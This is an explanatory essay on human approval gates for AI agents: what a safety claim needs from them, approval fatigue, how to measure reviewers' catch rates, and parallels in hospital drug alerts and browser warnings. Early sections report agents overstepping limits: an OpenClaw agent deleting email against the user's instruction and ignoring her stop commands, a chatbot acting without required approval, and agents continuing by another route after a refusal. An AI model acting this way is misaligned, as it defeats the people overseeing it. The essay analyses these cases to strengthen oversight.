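# Human approval of AI agent actions: approval fatigue, rubber-stamping and what a safety claim can rest on

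## What an approval gate is and what a safety claim needs from it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, which lets it run commands, edit files, send email or spend money on a user's behalf. Many agents have approval gates before consequential steps. An approval gate is a point at which an agent's action cannot run until a person approves it, and a permission prompt is the message that asks the person to approve or refuse the action. Developers cite approval gates as a reason to think their agents are safe. The strength of that reason depends on the software that blocks the action and on how people respond to the prompt. People were responding to similar prompts in hospitals, web browsers and control rooms long before AI agents existed.

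An instruction to wait for approval can be mistaken for an approval gate. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her email. According to the posts collected in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her much larger real inbox triggered compaction, a step in which the software condenses earlier text to fit the limit on how much the model can process at once. Compaction dropped her instruction. The agent trashed and archived hundreds of messages, and although she told it to stop from her phone, it continued until she ran to the computer and killed the processes.

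The story became exaggerated as it spread. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a speaker at the Mobile World Congress who described the agent deleting Yue's "entire inbox". The press accounts, including Krebs on Security (2026), rely on Yue's own posts and screenshots, so the explanation about compaction is hers. The agent's later reply doesn't help verify it. The agent wrote "I remember" and admitted breaking the rule, but Yue had just restated the rule in her question. The agent also reported saving a "hard rule" to its memory file, requiring explicit approval before any bulk operation, but this is another text instruction to the model, like the one that had just failed.

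Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, concludes from the incident that an instruction in ordinary language is "not necessarily an enforced authorization boundary". *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 permission systems and puts this kind of control at the bottom of its enforcement scale, among systems that have no known enforcement mechanism and rely on the agent's best effort to comply. A gate has to sit outside the model. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface, and Yan places a proxy there, a small program between the agent and the tool. The proxy forwards each call, blocks it or holds it until a person answers. Every call still passes through the proxy, whatever compaction removes from the model's working text.

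OpenClaw had something of this kind by May 2026. According to its security documentation online that month, users can require approval for commands on the host machine, but by default those commands run without it, which the maintainers call a deliberate choice about user experience. The documentation postdates the incident and the setting covers commands, so it doesn't establish what safeguards, if any, limited what Yue's agent could do with her mail in February.

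### Two claims that need different evidence

An argument that a system is safe enough usually takes the form of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the standard definition, "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case starts from a top claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supports those with evidence such as test results, logs and measurements.

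A defeater is a reason that, if true, would break a step of that argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) says a safety case should explain how its makers have addressed each defeater or why it is no concern. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes undermining defeaters, which attack the evidence, from undercutting defeaters, which accept the evidence but attack the inference drawn from it. Suppose a log appears to show that a person approved every deletion an agent carried out. The objection that the log misses deletions made through the browser is an undermining defeater. The objection that the person approves everything is an undercutting defeater, because the log could be accurate without showing that anybody judged the deletions acceptable.

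People who say "a human approves every risky action" are usually making two claims. The first is that the software runs no consequential action without approval, and the second is that reviewers refuse the dangerous actions. An engineer can support the first claim by reading the code, trying to get around the gate and comparing the log of approvals with the log of actions. That work is not evidence for the second claim, which is an empirical claim about specific people and depends on the prompts they read and the pace at which they read them.

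Either claim can hold without the other. A gate that works perfectly satisfies the software claim, but it protects nobody if the person clicks yes to everything. In Yue's case, the software claim failed. She was alert, knew what was wrong and was trying to say no, but no software enforced her refusal. More vigilance would not have saved her email, so her case is not evidence about whether people approve too readily.

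*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for a coding agent. It sets out defeaters (reasons a claim might fail) separately alongside the claims, and concludes only that a case for deployment could exist once the specified controls are in place and the evidence has been collected and meets its objectives. The same condition applies to an approval gate, so a plan to have one, or a sentence in a system's instructions, does not yet support a safety claim.

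### The chain behind "a person would have refused"

For a gate to stop a dangerous action, all of the following have to happen:

1. The software routes the action to a person.
2. The prompt describes the action truthfully.
3. The person notices what the prompt is about.
4. The person understands what the action would do.
5. The person refuses.
6. The refusal holds.

Routing can fail without the user noticing. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With its "Needs approval" setting on, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking. The browser console showed that the software had marked the call as requiring no approval. When asked why, the chatbot answered that it had inferred permission from the user's request. Creating a draft is among the least harmful actions an agent can take, and these products change from month to month. Still, a user who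 picked that setting would reasonably have believed that they would be asked to approve every such call, and they could turn off the automatic approvals only by blocking the tool. ChatGPT's agent mode worked in a remote browser whose permissions the researchers could not set. It opened Gmail there without asking, although that step needed permission elsewhere in ChatGPT.

A truthful prompt has to match the action that will run, including its arguments, and the match has to hold until the action runs. Otherwise a person can approve one command and the machine can execute a slightly different one. OpenClaw's approval mode ties the approval to the exact request and rejects any edits to the command, working directory or session after the request is sent. If the software cannot identify the single file that an approved command would execute, it denies the command.

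A person may read every word of an approval prompt without understanding what they are approving. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), prompts tend to show commands rather than their effects on files, which are what matter. It gives the example of *python3 setup.py*, which looks like routine installation, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The problem is harder when each step is acceptable but the sequence is not. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a customer list and to send email, but not to email the list to outsiders. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) concludes that approving actions one at a time cannot detect such combinations, and that a full log reveals them only to reviewers willing to reconstruct the sequence.

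A reviewer who understands the risk of an action may still approve it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interprets some repeated approvals by software practitioners as a product of delivery pressure. Clearer wording won't help when someone sees the risk but approves the action anyway because the release is tonight.

A refusal also has to cover what the person meant to forbid. One interviewee in the same study refused several requests, watched the agent carry on by another approach, and could no longer tell whether it respected the boundary they had tried to set. The gate may have worked perfectly each time it fired, but the person wanted to forbid an outcome, and the software recorded each refusal as applying to only one way of reaching it.

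A test of reviewers measures only one of the three rates that determine how many dangerous actions a gate stops. As an invented example, suppose reviewers in a test refuse 80% of dangerous requests. If the software sends only 90% of dangerous actions to a reviewer, and 95% of refusals prevent the action, the gate stops 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 68%, of dangerous actions. Using 80% as the gate's overall rate in a safety case would assume that the other two rates are 100%.

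### What to measure

Five quantities describe how a gate performs. The approval rate is the share of all requests that the reviewer approves. The catch rate is the share of dangerous or wrong requests that the reviewer refuses, and the needless refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses. The base rate is the share of all requests that are dangerous or wrong. Review time is the time the reviewer spends on a request before deciding.

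The approval rate is the easiest measure to collect, since any log contains it, but it is also the least informative. If 5 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, three quite different reviewers could produce a log with 970 approvals (97%) and 30 refusals.

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused (of 5) | Harmless requests refused (of 995) | Approval rate | Catch rate | Needless refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
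| Careful: refuses all 5 dangerous requests and 25 harmless ones | 5 | 25 | 97% | 100% | 2.5% |
| Random: refuses any 30 | 0.15 on average | 29.85 on average | 97% | 3% on average | 3% on average |
| Misguided: refuses 30 that look odd and are harmless | 0 | 30 | 97% | 0% | 3.0% |

The random reviewer approves all five dangerous requests in about 86% of such batches, but the approval rate does not distinguish this reviewer from the careful one.

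A little algebra shows why. Write *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the needless refusal rate. Then

approval rate = 1 − *b* × *c* − (1 − *b*) × *f*

With *b* at 0.005, the catch rate has a weight of half a percent in the approval rate. If needless refusals stay at 25 per 1,000 requests, the approval rate rises only from 97% to 97.5% when the catch rate falls from 100% to zero. The approval rate therefore reflects almost entirely how often the reviewer refuses harmless requests. It depends even less on the catch rate when dangerous requests are rarer, and a reasonably well-behaved agent will make few of them.

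A high approval rate therefore does not show that a reviewer is rubber-stamping, which means approving requests without judging them, whatever the cause. A perfect reviewer in this example would approve 99.5% of requests, more than any of the three reviewers in the table. Critics of approval gates tend to treat a high approval rate as conclusive. Defenders can make the opposite mistake of citing the 3% of refusals as proof that somebody is paying attention, even though the random reviewer also refuses 3%.

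Review time is a bit more useful, but only for showing that a review was inadequate. A person who approved a forty-line script in one second did not read it. A long review time is much weaker evidence of a careful review. Software usually records the time between the prompt and the answer, which is only an upper limit on the time the reviewer spent thinking, since they may have been away from the screen.

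A safety case needs the catch rate, the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer refuses. Ordinary logs can't supply it because they don't show which requests were dangerous, and a system that could identify those would hardly need a reviewer. Operators can estimate the rate with seeded test requests, which are known-bad requests placed among real ones, and researchers can estimate it by scripting dangerous actions in an experiment. In both cases, the planted requests may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

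### Four causes of rubber-stamping

People approve without judging for different reasons, and a remedy for one of them can leave the others exactly where they were.

Habituation means that a person responds less to a stimulus because they have seen it many times. Someone can stop noticing a prompt that always appears as the same grey box with the button in the same corner, even when they are rested and not busy. Changing how the prompt looks may help, as may saving its most striking form for rare occasions.

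Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as approval requests accumulate. Hospital researchers use "alert fatigue" for the same decline in response to repeated warnings. Approval fatigue can look the same as habituation from outside, but it comes from the load, so two hundred varied prompts in an afternoon would still wear a person out. The obvious remedy is to send fewer requests or share them among more people.

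Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It can occur without repetition or tiredness. A fresh reviewer may approve their first request because the agent has been right so far, or because the prompt is labeled "low risk". Reducing the number of prompts does nothing to prevent this. Evidence that doesn't come from the agent might help, as might requiring reviewers to commit to a view before seeing the machine's.

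The remaining cause is that the reviewer, though attentive and even suspicious, cannot tell what the command would do. Rest or a redesigned button won't fix this. The prompt has to state the consequences, such as which files will be deleted, who will receive the message, and whether anyone can undo the action.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of failures by agents working on filesystems, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had switched on a mode that approves everything without prompting ("YOLO mode"), and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to decide on, so some reports must fall under both headings. The paper attributes the 80 to decision fatigue, because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. That is plausible, though some people surely switch the prompts off on the first day because they find them annoying. If the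 paper is right, fatigue caused a failure at routing, since actions no longer went to the user for approval. A study that only observes people answering prompts would miss those users. The counts come from a collection of failures, so they don't show how often approval works.

The reason a user keeps approving requests matters for product design. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and should not be treated as growing trust. An agent that loosens its own permissions because the user has approved the last fifty requests could be gaining autonomy because the user is tired.

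Approval logs won't show why a reviewer approved a bad request, but seeding test requests that should be rejected might. A reviewer who misses the first one despite having plenty of time probably didn't understand it or trusted the agent. If the catch rate starts high, falls over a session and recovers the next morning, fatigue is the more likely cause. Habituation should produce a catch rate that recovers when the approval prompt looks different. Most reviewers will have several of these problems at once.

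### How current products and guidance use approval gates

Among the controls in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), runtime approval is the only one that pauses the agent so a person can make a decision. Products differ in what they require the person to approve. Some require approval for each command. Devin, a coding agent, requires it for a plan and later for the finished code change. OpenAI's Codex requests approval when it needs to go beyond its sandbox, the restricted area in which it can work freely. Approving a plan involves far fewer prompts than approving each command, but each approval covers actions that nobody has seen yet.

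Approval gates commonly filter actions automatically and send only some to a person. In the "Approval Gate" pattern of *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), the software first applies rules that block dangerous actions, then rules that allow low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a human. It sorts actions by whether they can be reversed and how much damage they could do. This reduces fatigue because reviewers see fewer actions. However, the safety claim then depends partly on the sorting, because a dangerous action misclassified as low-risk never reaches a reviewer.

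Four of the five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried asked the user for decisions at least some of the time. The alternative to asking was usually a classifier, a model that automatically decides whether an action can run, must be blocked or needs a person's decision. Users often had little visibility into the classifier or control over it. Codex's automatic reviewer was off by default, and users could turn it on for a whole session but not for individual tools.

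Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes sending every action to a human as an anti-pattern that produces "reviewer fatigue and rubber-stamp approvals". It recommends letting read-only operations run without approval, requiring one reviewer for low-risk writes, and requiring stricter approval for payments, deletions and external messages. Fixed rules should decide which level of approval an action needs, because a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent can be manipulated in the same way. Reviewers should see the proposed action along with the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences. If nobody answers in time, the safe default is usually to block the action.

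AWS also tells operators to log who decided, what they decided and when, and to periodically check the workflow's metrics for signs of fatigue. Those records give an approval rate and an upper limit on review time. None of AWS's seven implementation steps would produce a catch rate.

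## Drug-safety alerts in hospital prescribing

Hospital software has interrupted doctors with drug-safety warnings for more than twenty years, and researchers have counted how often doctors dismiss them. Some have also checked patients' charts to see whether the doctors were right, which approval logs don't record.

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software checks the order against the patient's record and a drug database, which hospitals often license from a supplier. It shows an alert if it finds a problem, such as a recorded allergy, a harmful interaction with another drug, a duplicate prescription or an unusual dose. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes the version that Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore used in 2013. A window opened when the doctor tried to sign the orders, and the doctor had to respond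 before continuing. Clicking "Override" placed the order anyway, and "Erase Order" cancelled it. One order could produce as many as 18 alerts. Allergy, duplicate and interaction warnings for the same drug shared one window, in the same font and color.

Prescribers override an alert when they go ahead with an order despite the warning. Most alerts are soft, meaning prescribers can dismiss them with a click or by choosing a reason from a list. A hard stop blocks the order.

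In prescribing, the doctor proposes the action and the software warns, whereas at an approval gate the agent proposes and a person can refuse. A doctor who overrides an alert is preferring their own judgment to the software's, so a high override rate isn't evidence of automation bias, which would make overrides rarer. The doctor has also usually thought about the order and may know things about the patient that the software doesn't, while a person approving an agent's command may be seeing it for the first time. Both alerts and approval gates frequently interrupt people with messages that rarely matter.

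### How often doctors override

*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Doctors overrode fewer warnings of serious overdoses, 27% in the one study that reported them separately. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covered 23 studies and found almost the same overall range, 46.2% to 96.2%.

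Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted every interaction alert shown to prescribers for inpatients at a 326-bed hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, in 2020. Doctors placed 92,272 drug orders, which produced 7,098 alerts, or about one for every 13 orders. They overrode 6,551 of the alerts, about 92%. The reason they gave was "will monitor as recommended" in 33% of overrides, that they would adjust the dose in 27%, and that the patient had already tolerated the combination in 26%. They gave no reason in 13%. The researchers did not check what happened to the patients.

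### Whether the overrides were right

An override rate of 92%, like a high approval rate, doesn't by itself show carelessness. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that only one alert in eleven called for action before the patient's next regular visit. For the rest, the doctor had already dealt with the problem or the alert was irrelevant to that patient. A doctor who acted on that one and dismissed the other ten would have an override rate of 91%.

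To judge whether overrides were appropriate, researchers have pharmacists or doctors check patients' charts against written criteria. A review by Poly and colleagues found that the share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, depending on the study and the type of alert. One study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, is useful because it applied one method to several types of alert in outpatient prescribing. The last column of this table multiplies that study's figures to estimate how many of every 100 alerts doctors wrongly overrode, assuming that the overrides the reviewers checked were typical.

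| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrong overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |
| Suggestion based on the patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48 |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Adjustment for poor kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at nearly the same rate, but the reviewers would have objected to about 6 overrides per 100 allergy alerts and 69 per 100 kidney alerts. Doctors overrode duplicate-drug alerts far less often than allergy alerts, but made about the same number of wrong overrides. For these alerts, the override rate alone is therefore almost no help in finding where doctors were making mistakes.

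Across the studies in Poly and colleagues' review, reviewers judged between 0% and 84% of overrides of drug-interaction alerts to be appropriate. Some of that spread must come from differences between hospitals and their alerts, and some from differences in the reviewers' criteria. Reviewers within a study agreed closely, but this only means that they applied the same criteria in the same way.

Criteria for judging responses to alerts often accept a stated reason such as "will monitor", which is a promise about the future. Van der Sijs, van Gelder and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding handling of drug safety alerts*, questioned whether this reason is safe. In a simulation, they found that doctors mostly handled alerts correctly but often used incorrect rules and reasoning. A doctor who does this will score well until the same reasoning gives the wrong answer for another patient.

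The closest thing to a catch rate in this literature comes from a 2002 study by Oppenheim and colleagues of doses for patients with kidney problems, which van der Sijs's 2006 review summarizes. Doctors overrode 68% of all the dose alerts but 48% of those that were correct for the patient, so they could tell correct alerts from false ones to some extent. The 48% isn't quite a failure rate, because a doctor can have good reason to override a correct alert. In a study by Weingart and colleagues, also summarized in the review, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' overrides of valid alerts.

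Three studies in the 2006 review found that patients had adverse events after 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overridden alerts. Two of them also counted preventable events, which followed 0.8% of overrides in one study and none in the other. If the 0.8% carried over to the hospital in Medina, its 6,551 overrides would have been followed by about 50 preventable events in a year. All five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that looked at adverse events linked inappropriate overrides to an increase in them.

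### How much of it is fatigue

Hospital researchers usually blame high override rates on alert fatigue, and doctors give a similar account. In the studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed in 2006, the most important reason doctors gave for overriding alerts was that they were irrelevant, repeated or not serious.

If fatigue were the main cause of overrides, hospitals with more alerts should override a higher share of them. The 2006 review found no such relationship, though it had few studies to compare. Comparisons between hospitals are also a poor test, since a hospital with few alerts may have chosen better ones.

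Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue on the same records. One was overload, in which people have too much to process and too little capacity to pick out what matters. The other was desensitization, or habituation. The records covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations that were due, from 2010 to mid-2013.

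Clinicians' workload made no detectable difference to the share of reminders they accepted. Those who saw more patients than the median accepted 20.7%, and those who saw fewer accepted 21.7%. Acceptance was much lower among clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median (15.8%) than among the others (26.7%). In a model that allowed for other factors, each additional reminder per visit lowered the likelihood of acceptance by 30%. The likelihood of acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of reminders that were repeats (the same reminder, to the same clinician, for the same patient, in the same year) rose by five percentage points.

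To test for desensitization, the researchers tracked whether acceptance of six newly introduced reminders started high and then fell. It did for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, and they thought this was probably because patients who came in late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

These results are consistent with people coping badly with many uninformative messages, but there are other possible explanations. A clinician who has time for only one reminder per visit will accept half of them when there are two and a third when there are three, without becoming any less attentive. Clinicians who overrode a drug alert also overrode its later repeats for the same patient 99.9% of the time. They may have been clicking automatically, or they may have already settled the question and kept the same answer because the facts hadn't changed.

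The workload finding also has limits. Ancker and colleagues counted patients and visits per year but had no data on time pressure or interruptions, so their figures would not show a doctor tiring over the course of a day. Clinicians also accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, which left almost no room for acceptance to fall further and made the statistical results for those alerts weaker.

Some evidence suggests that doctors become less responsive to alerts over time. Ancker and colleagues cite a 2012 trial by Embi and Leonard in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In a study in the 2006 review, override rates for allergy alerts rose from about 50% to 75% over five years. Hospitals may add more or worse alerts over such a long period, so a slow rise in overrides doesn't prove that doctors got tired of them.

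Asking doctors whether they feel fatigued can also mislead. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, some clinicians said they felt less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A survey about fatigue would not identify these clinicians as having a problem.

### Severity tiers

One way to help doctors tell serious alerts from trivial ones at a glance is to make the two look and behave differently. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions, only one of which sorted its alerts by severity. According to the summary in *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at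 the hospital with tiers and 34% at the hospital without them.

The 100% acceptance rate for the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers is much less impressive than it looks. A lecture slide titled *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates* notes that these alerts were hard stops, which doctors could not override. Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009) puts them at only 0.2% of all alerts.

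The figure for the next tier down is more informative, because doctors could still override those alerts. According to the slide, they accepted 29% at the hospital with tiers and 11% at the other. The slide attributes the difference to reduced fatigue, since the hospital with tiers interrupted its doctors less often. That may be right, but the hospitals may also have differed in their doctors, patients and habits. The figures also don't show how many of the additional orders that doctors cancelled were mistaken.

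### The warfarin trial

A randomized trial at two Philadelphia hospitals avoided the problem of comparing different hospitals. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, who led the trial, called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter" in Penn Medicine's announcement of the results.

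*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial that randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly resident physicians, to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, as the hospital already did. In the other group, a clinician who tried to order one of the two drugs for a patient already taking the other got a near-hard stop. The software refused the order and displayed a message describing the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians could get around the block by calling the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the pneumonia exception only seven times.

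The researchers counted it as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57%) in the near-hard-stop group. In the control group, clinicians did not reorder in 20 of the 148 cases (13.5%) where the order would have triggered the alert. Strom and Schinnar describe the near-hard-stop group as 88% less likely to reorder the drug, but that figure matches the difference in odds. The share of cases in which clinicians reordered was about half as high, at 43% compared with 86.5%. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

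The hospital's ethics board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical, because the alert seemed so certain to work that withholding it from the control group would be wrong. The board approved the trial on condition that the researchers check monthly for unintended effects, then stopped it after about six months because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had treatment delayed or missed. One got the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, never got it as a preventive treatment. The other two got warfarin late, one by a day and one by three days. None of the four was harmed, according to Penn Medicine.

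Those four patients were about one in 13 of the 52 for whom the alert fired. In the terms used for approval gates, these were needless refusals. The trial counted every order that a clinician did not repeat as the desired response, so its measure of success could not separate needless refusals from good ones. Some patients need both drugs. Penn Medicine gives patients with HIV as an example, and says that about 300 patients a year still received both at its hospitals under the pharmacist system.

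The trial did not establish whether the near-hard stop did more good than harm. Strom and Schinnar say that this would have required reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many bled. Stopping the trial may have been the right decision, but the board was weighing four known delays against an unknown number of bleeds that the alert may have prevented. Tests of any approval gate that is hard to get past would face the same difficulty, because delays are easier to observe than prevented harm.

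### Fewer alerts

Another approach is to show fewer alerts and hope that doctors read the rest. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview switched off its "intermediate" interaction alerts and kept only the "severe" ones. The hospital's researchers compared the five months before and after the change. They looked at orders that had triggered just one alert, so that they could be sure which warning a doctor was responding to.

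| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Drug allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled but stayed below 4%, even though every remaining interaction alert was for a "severe" interaction. Doctors accepted duplicate-drug alerts no more often than before, and they accepted slightly fewer allergy alerts. This is disappointing if removing noise was supposed to free up attention for other alerts. The higher acceptance rate for interaction alerts may also not reflect a change in doctors' behavior. The researchers could not separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period, and they acknowledge that doctors may have been accepting severe alerts at the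 same rate all along.

Doctors cancelled 398 orders after interaction alerts in the first period and 175 in the second. Some of the additional cancellations in the first period were probably unnecessary, but the hospital had no measure of how many had prevented an error. A filter can raise the acceptance rate while reducing the number of dangerous orders stopped.

It is also hard to choose which alerts to switch off. *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2008) found that switching off interaction alerts for a whole hospital was problematic. Doctors differed in what they knew about drugs and departments differed in how routinely they monitored patients, so an alert that is a nuisance in one ward may be the only safeguard in another.

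Doctors seem to take alerts more seriously when the unimportant ones are screened out more carefully. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at primary care practices that had screened their interaction alerts this way. Doctors accepted 40% of the 24,849 alerts, compared with about 8% in Medina. Even with this screening, the researchers judged only 68% of 496 overrides by the doctors who overrode most often to be appropriate. The other 32% included combinations that could cause heart damage or a dangerous fall in blood pressure.

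The newest proposals use the patient's own history to identify false alerts. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, studied 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023 at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital. Doctors overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug listed in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned related drugs. For 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the drug before, and for 52%, they had received it after the allergy was recorded. The researchers estimate that hospitals could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of these alerts.

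The estimate is a projection, since the researchers did not switch off any alerts or measure harm. It also assumes that a patient who received a drug tolerated it. This reasoning is circular, as the researchers partly acknowledge. If doctors override allergy alerts automatically, patients received the drugs partly through inattention, and a filter trained on those records would suppress alerts partly because doctors had ignored them before.

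In the Alabama data, doctors appear to have overridden some alerts automatically. They overrode 98.5% of alerts for potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. In informal conversations, doctors there told the researchers that they often expected false alerts and picked a meaningless reason, such as the menu's default. A log of stated reasons may therefore not show that people thought about their decisions.

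Other filtering studies also report reductions in alerts but little about patients. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* (Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues, 2022) proposed changes that were projected to eliminate about 32% of the most severe alerts at a hospital in Jeddah. A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, describes tiered alerts, required justifications and machine-learning filters as feasible in single-site studies. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) found only one study that reported patient outcomes from allergy alerts. There is decent evidence that hospitals can cut alerts a great deal, but very little on whether doing so reduces harm to patients.

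### An overdose at the University of California, San Francisco

In 2013 a 16-year-old patient at the university's children's hospital swallowed 38½ tablets of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the same antibiotic as in the Philadelphia trial, when he should have had one. Robert Wachter, a physician at the university, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

The resident who ordered the drug had calculated the dose from the patient's weight. A pharmacist asked her to change it to 160 milligrams, the amount in one tablet. She typed 160, but the form was still set to milligrams per kilogram. The patient weighed a little under 39 kilograms, so the order came to almost 39 times the intended dose.

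The software warned the doctor about the overdose, but she clicked past the alert. The pharmacist then got his own alert and also clicked past it. A robot packed the tablets. The nurse thought the number of tablets was strange, but she knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had already approved it. She scanned the barcode on the package, and the scanner confirmed that it matched the order. The patient took the tablets and later had a seizure, but survived.

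By Wachter's account, the alert for this enormous overdose looked much like the alerts for trivial ones, which doctors and pharmacists at the hospital saw constantly. The barcode scan made matters worse because it correctly matched the tablets to the mistaken order, which reassured the nurse.

The pharmacist's job is the closest in hospital prescribing to that of a reviewer at an approval gate. Someone else had proposed the action, and it could not go ahead until he approved it. He also had reason to expect the order to be right, because he had just asked for the correction.

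The nurse had noticed the problem, but the other two reviewers' approval helped persuade her that it wasn't one, so her judgment wasn't independent of theirs. Organizations often add reviewers on the assumption that each one is another chance to catch an error. If three people each miss half of such errors, and miss them independently, one error in eight gets through. That calculation doesn't hold when one reviewer relies on the others' approval.

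## Browser warnings and login approval prompts

Web browsers also interrupt people with warnings that are often false. Browser makers can record how millions of people respond, then redesign a warning and measure the difference within weeks.

Much of the research concerns certificate warnings. A site that uses HTTPS, which encrypts the connection, presents a certificate to prove its identity, and the browser shows a warning when it cannot verify the certificate. The cause may be an intruder intercepting the connection or a harmless mistake, such as a certificate that the site's owner forgot to renew, and the browser usually can't tell which. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that people dismiss to continue to the site, and the adherence rate is the share that they heed.

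### Laboratory results and field results

Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009), in *Crying Wolf*, showed certificate warnings to 100 people looking up information in a laboratory. On a bank's site, 90% clicked through the warnings in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, compared with 55% in Firefox 3. On a university library's site, the figures were 95% in Firefox 2, 100% in Internet Explorer 7 and 60% in Firefox 3. Studies like this helped persuade security specialists that people ignore warnings regardless of what the browser shows, although the Firefox 3 results did not fit that view well.

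The laboratory setting may have raised these rates. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment, 80% of participants clicked through in Firefox 3.5, but more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In a 2007 experiment by Schechter and colleagues, 36% of the people who used their own bank passwords clicked through, compared with 53% of all participants, some of whom were role-playing with a fake password.

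*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) avoided this problem by counting what people did during ordinary browsing. Its data came from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share it, and covered 25.4 million warnings over about two months in 2013. Besides certificate warnings, the study counted warnings about malware sites, which infect computers, and phishing sites, which trick people into giving up passwords.

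| Type of warning | Click-through in Firefox | Click-through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People ignored between 7% and 70% of warnings across the six categories, and they heeded most warnings in every category except Chrome's certificate warnings. If people routinely ignored warnings, all six rates would be high and close together.

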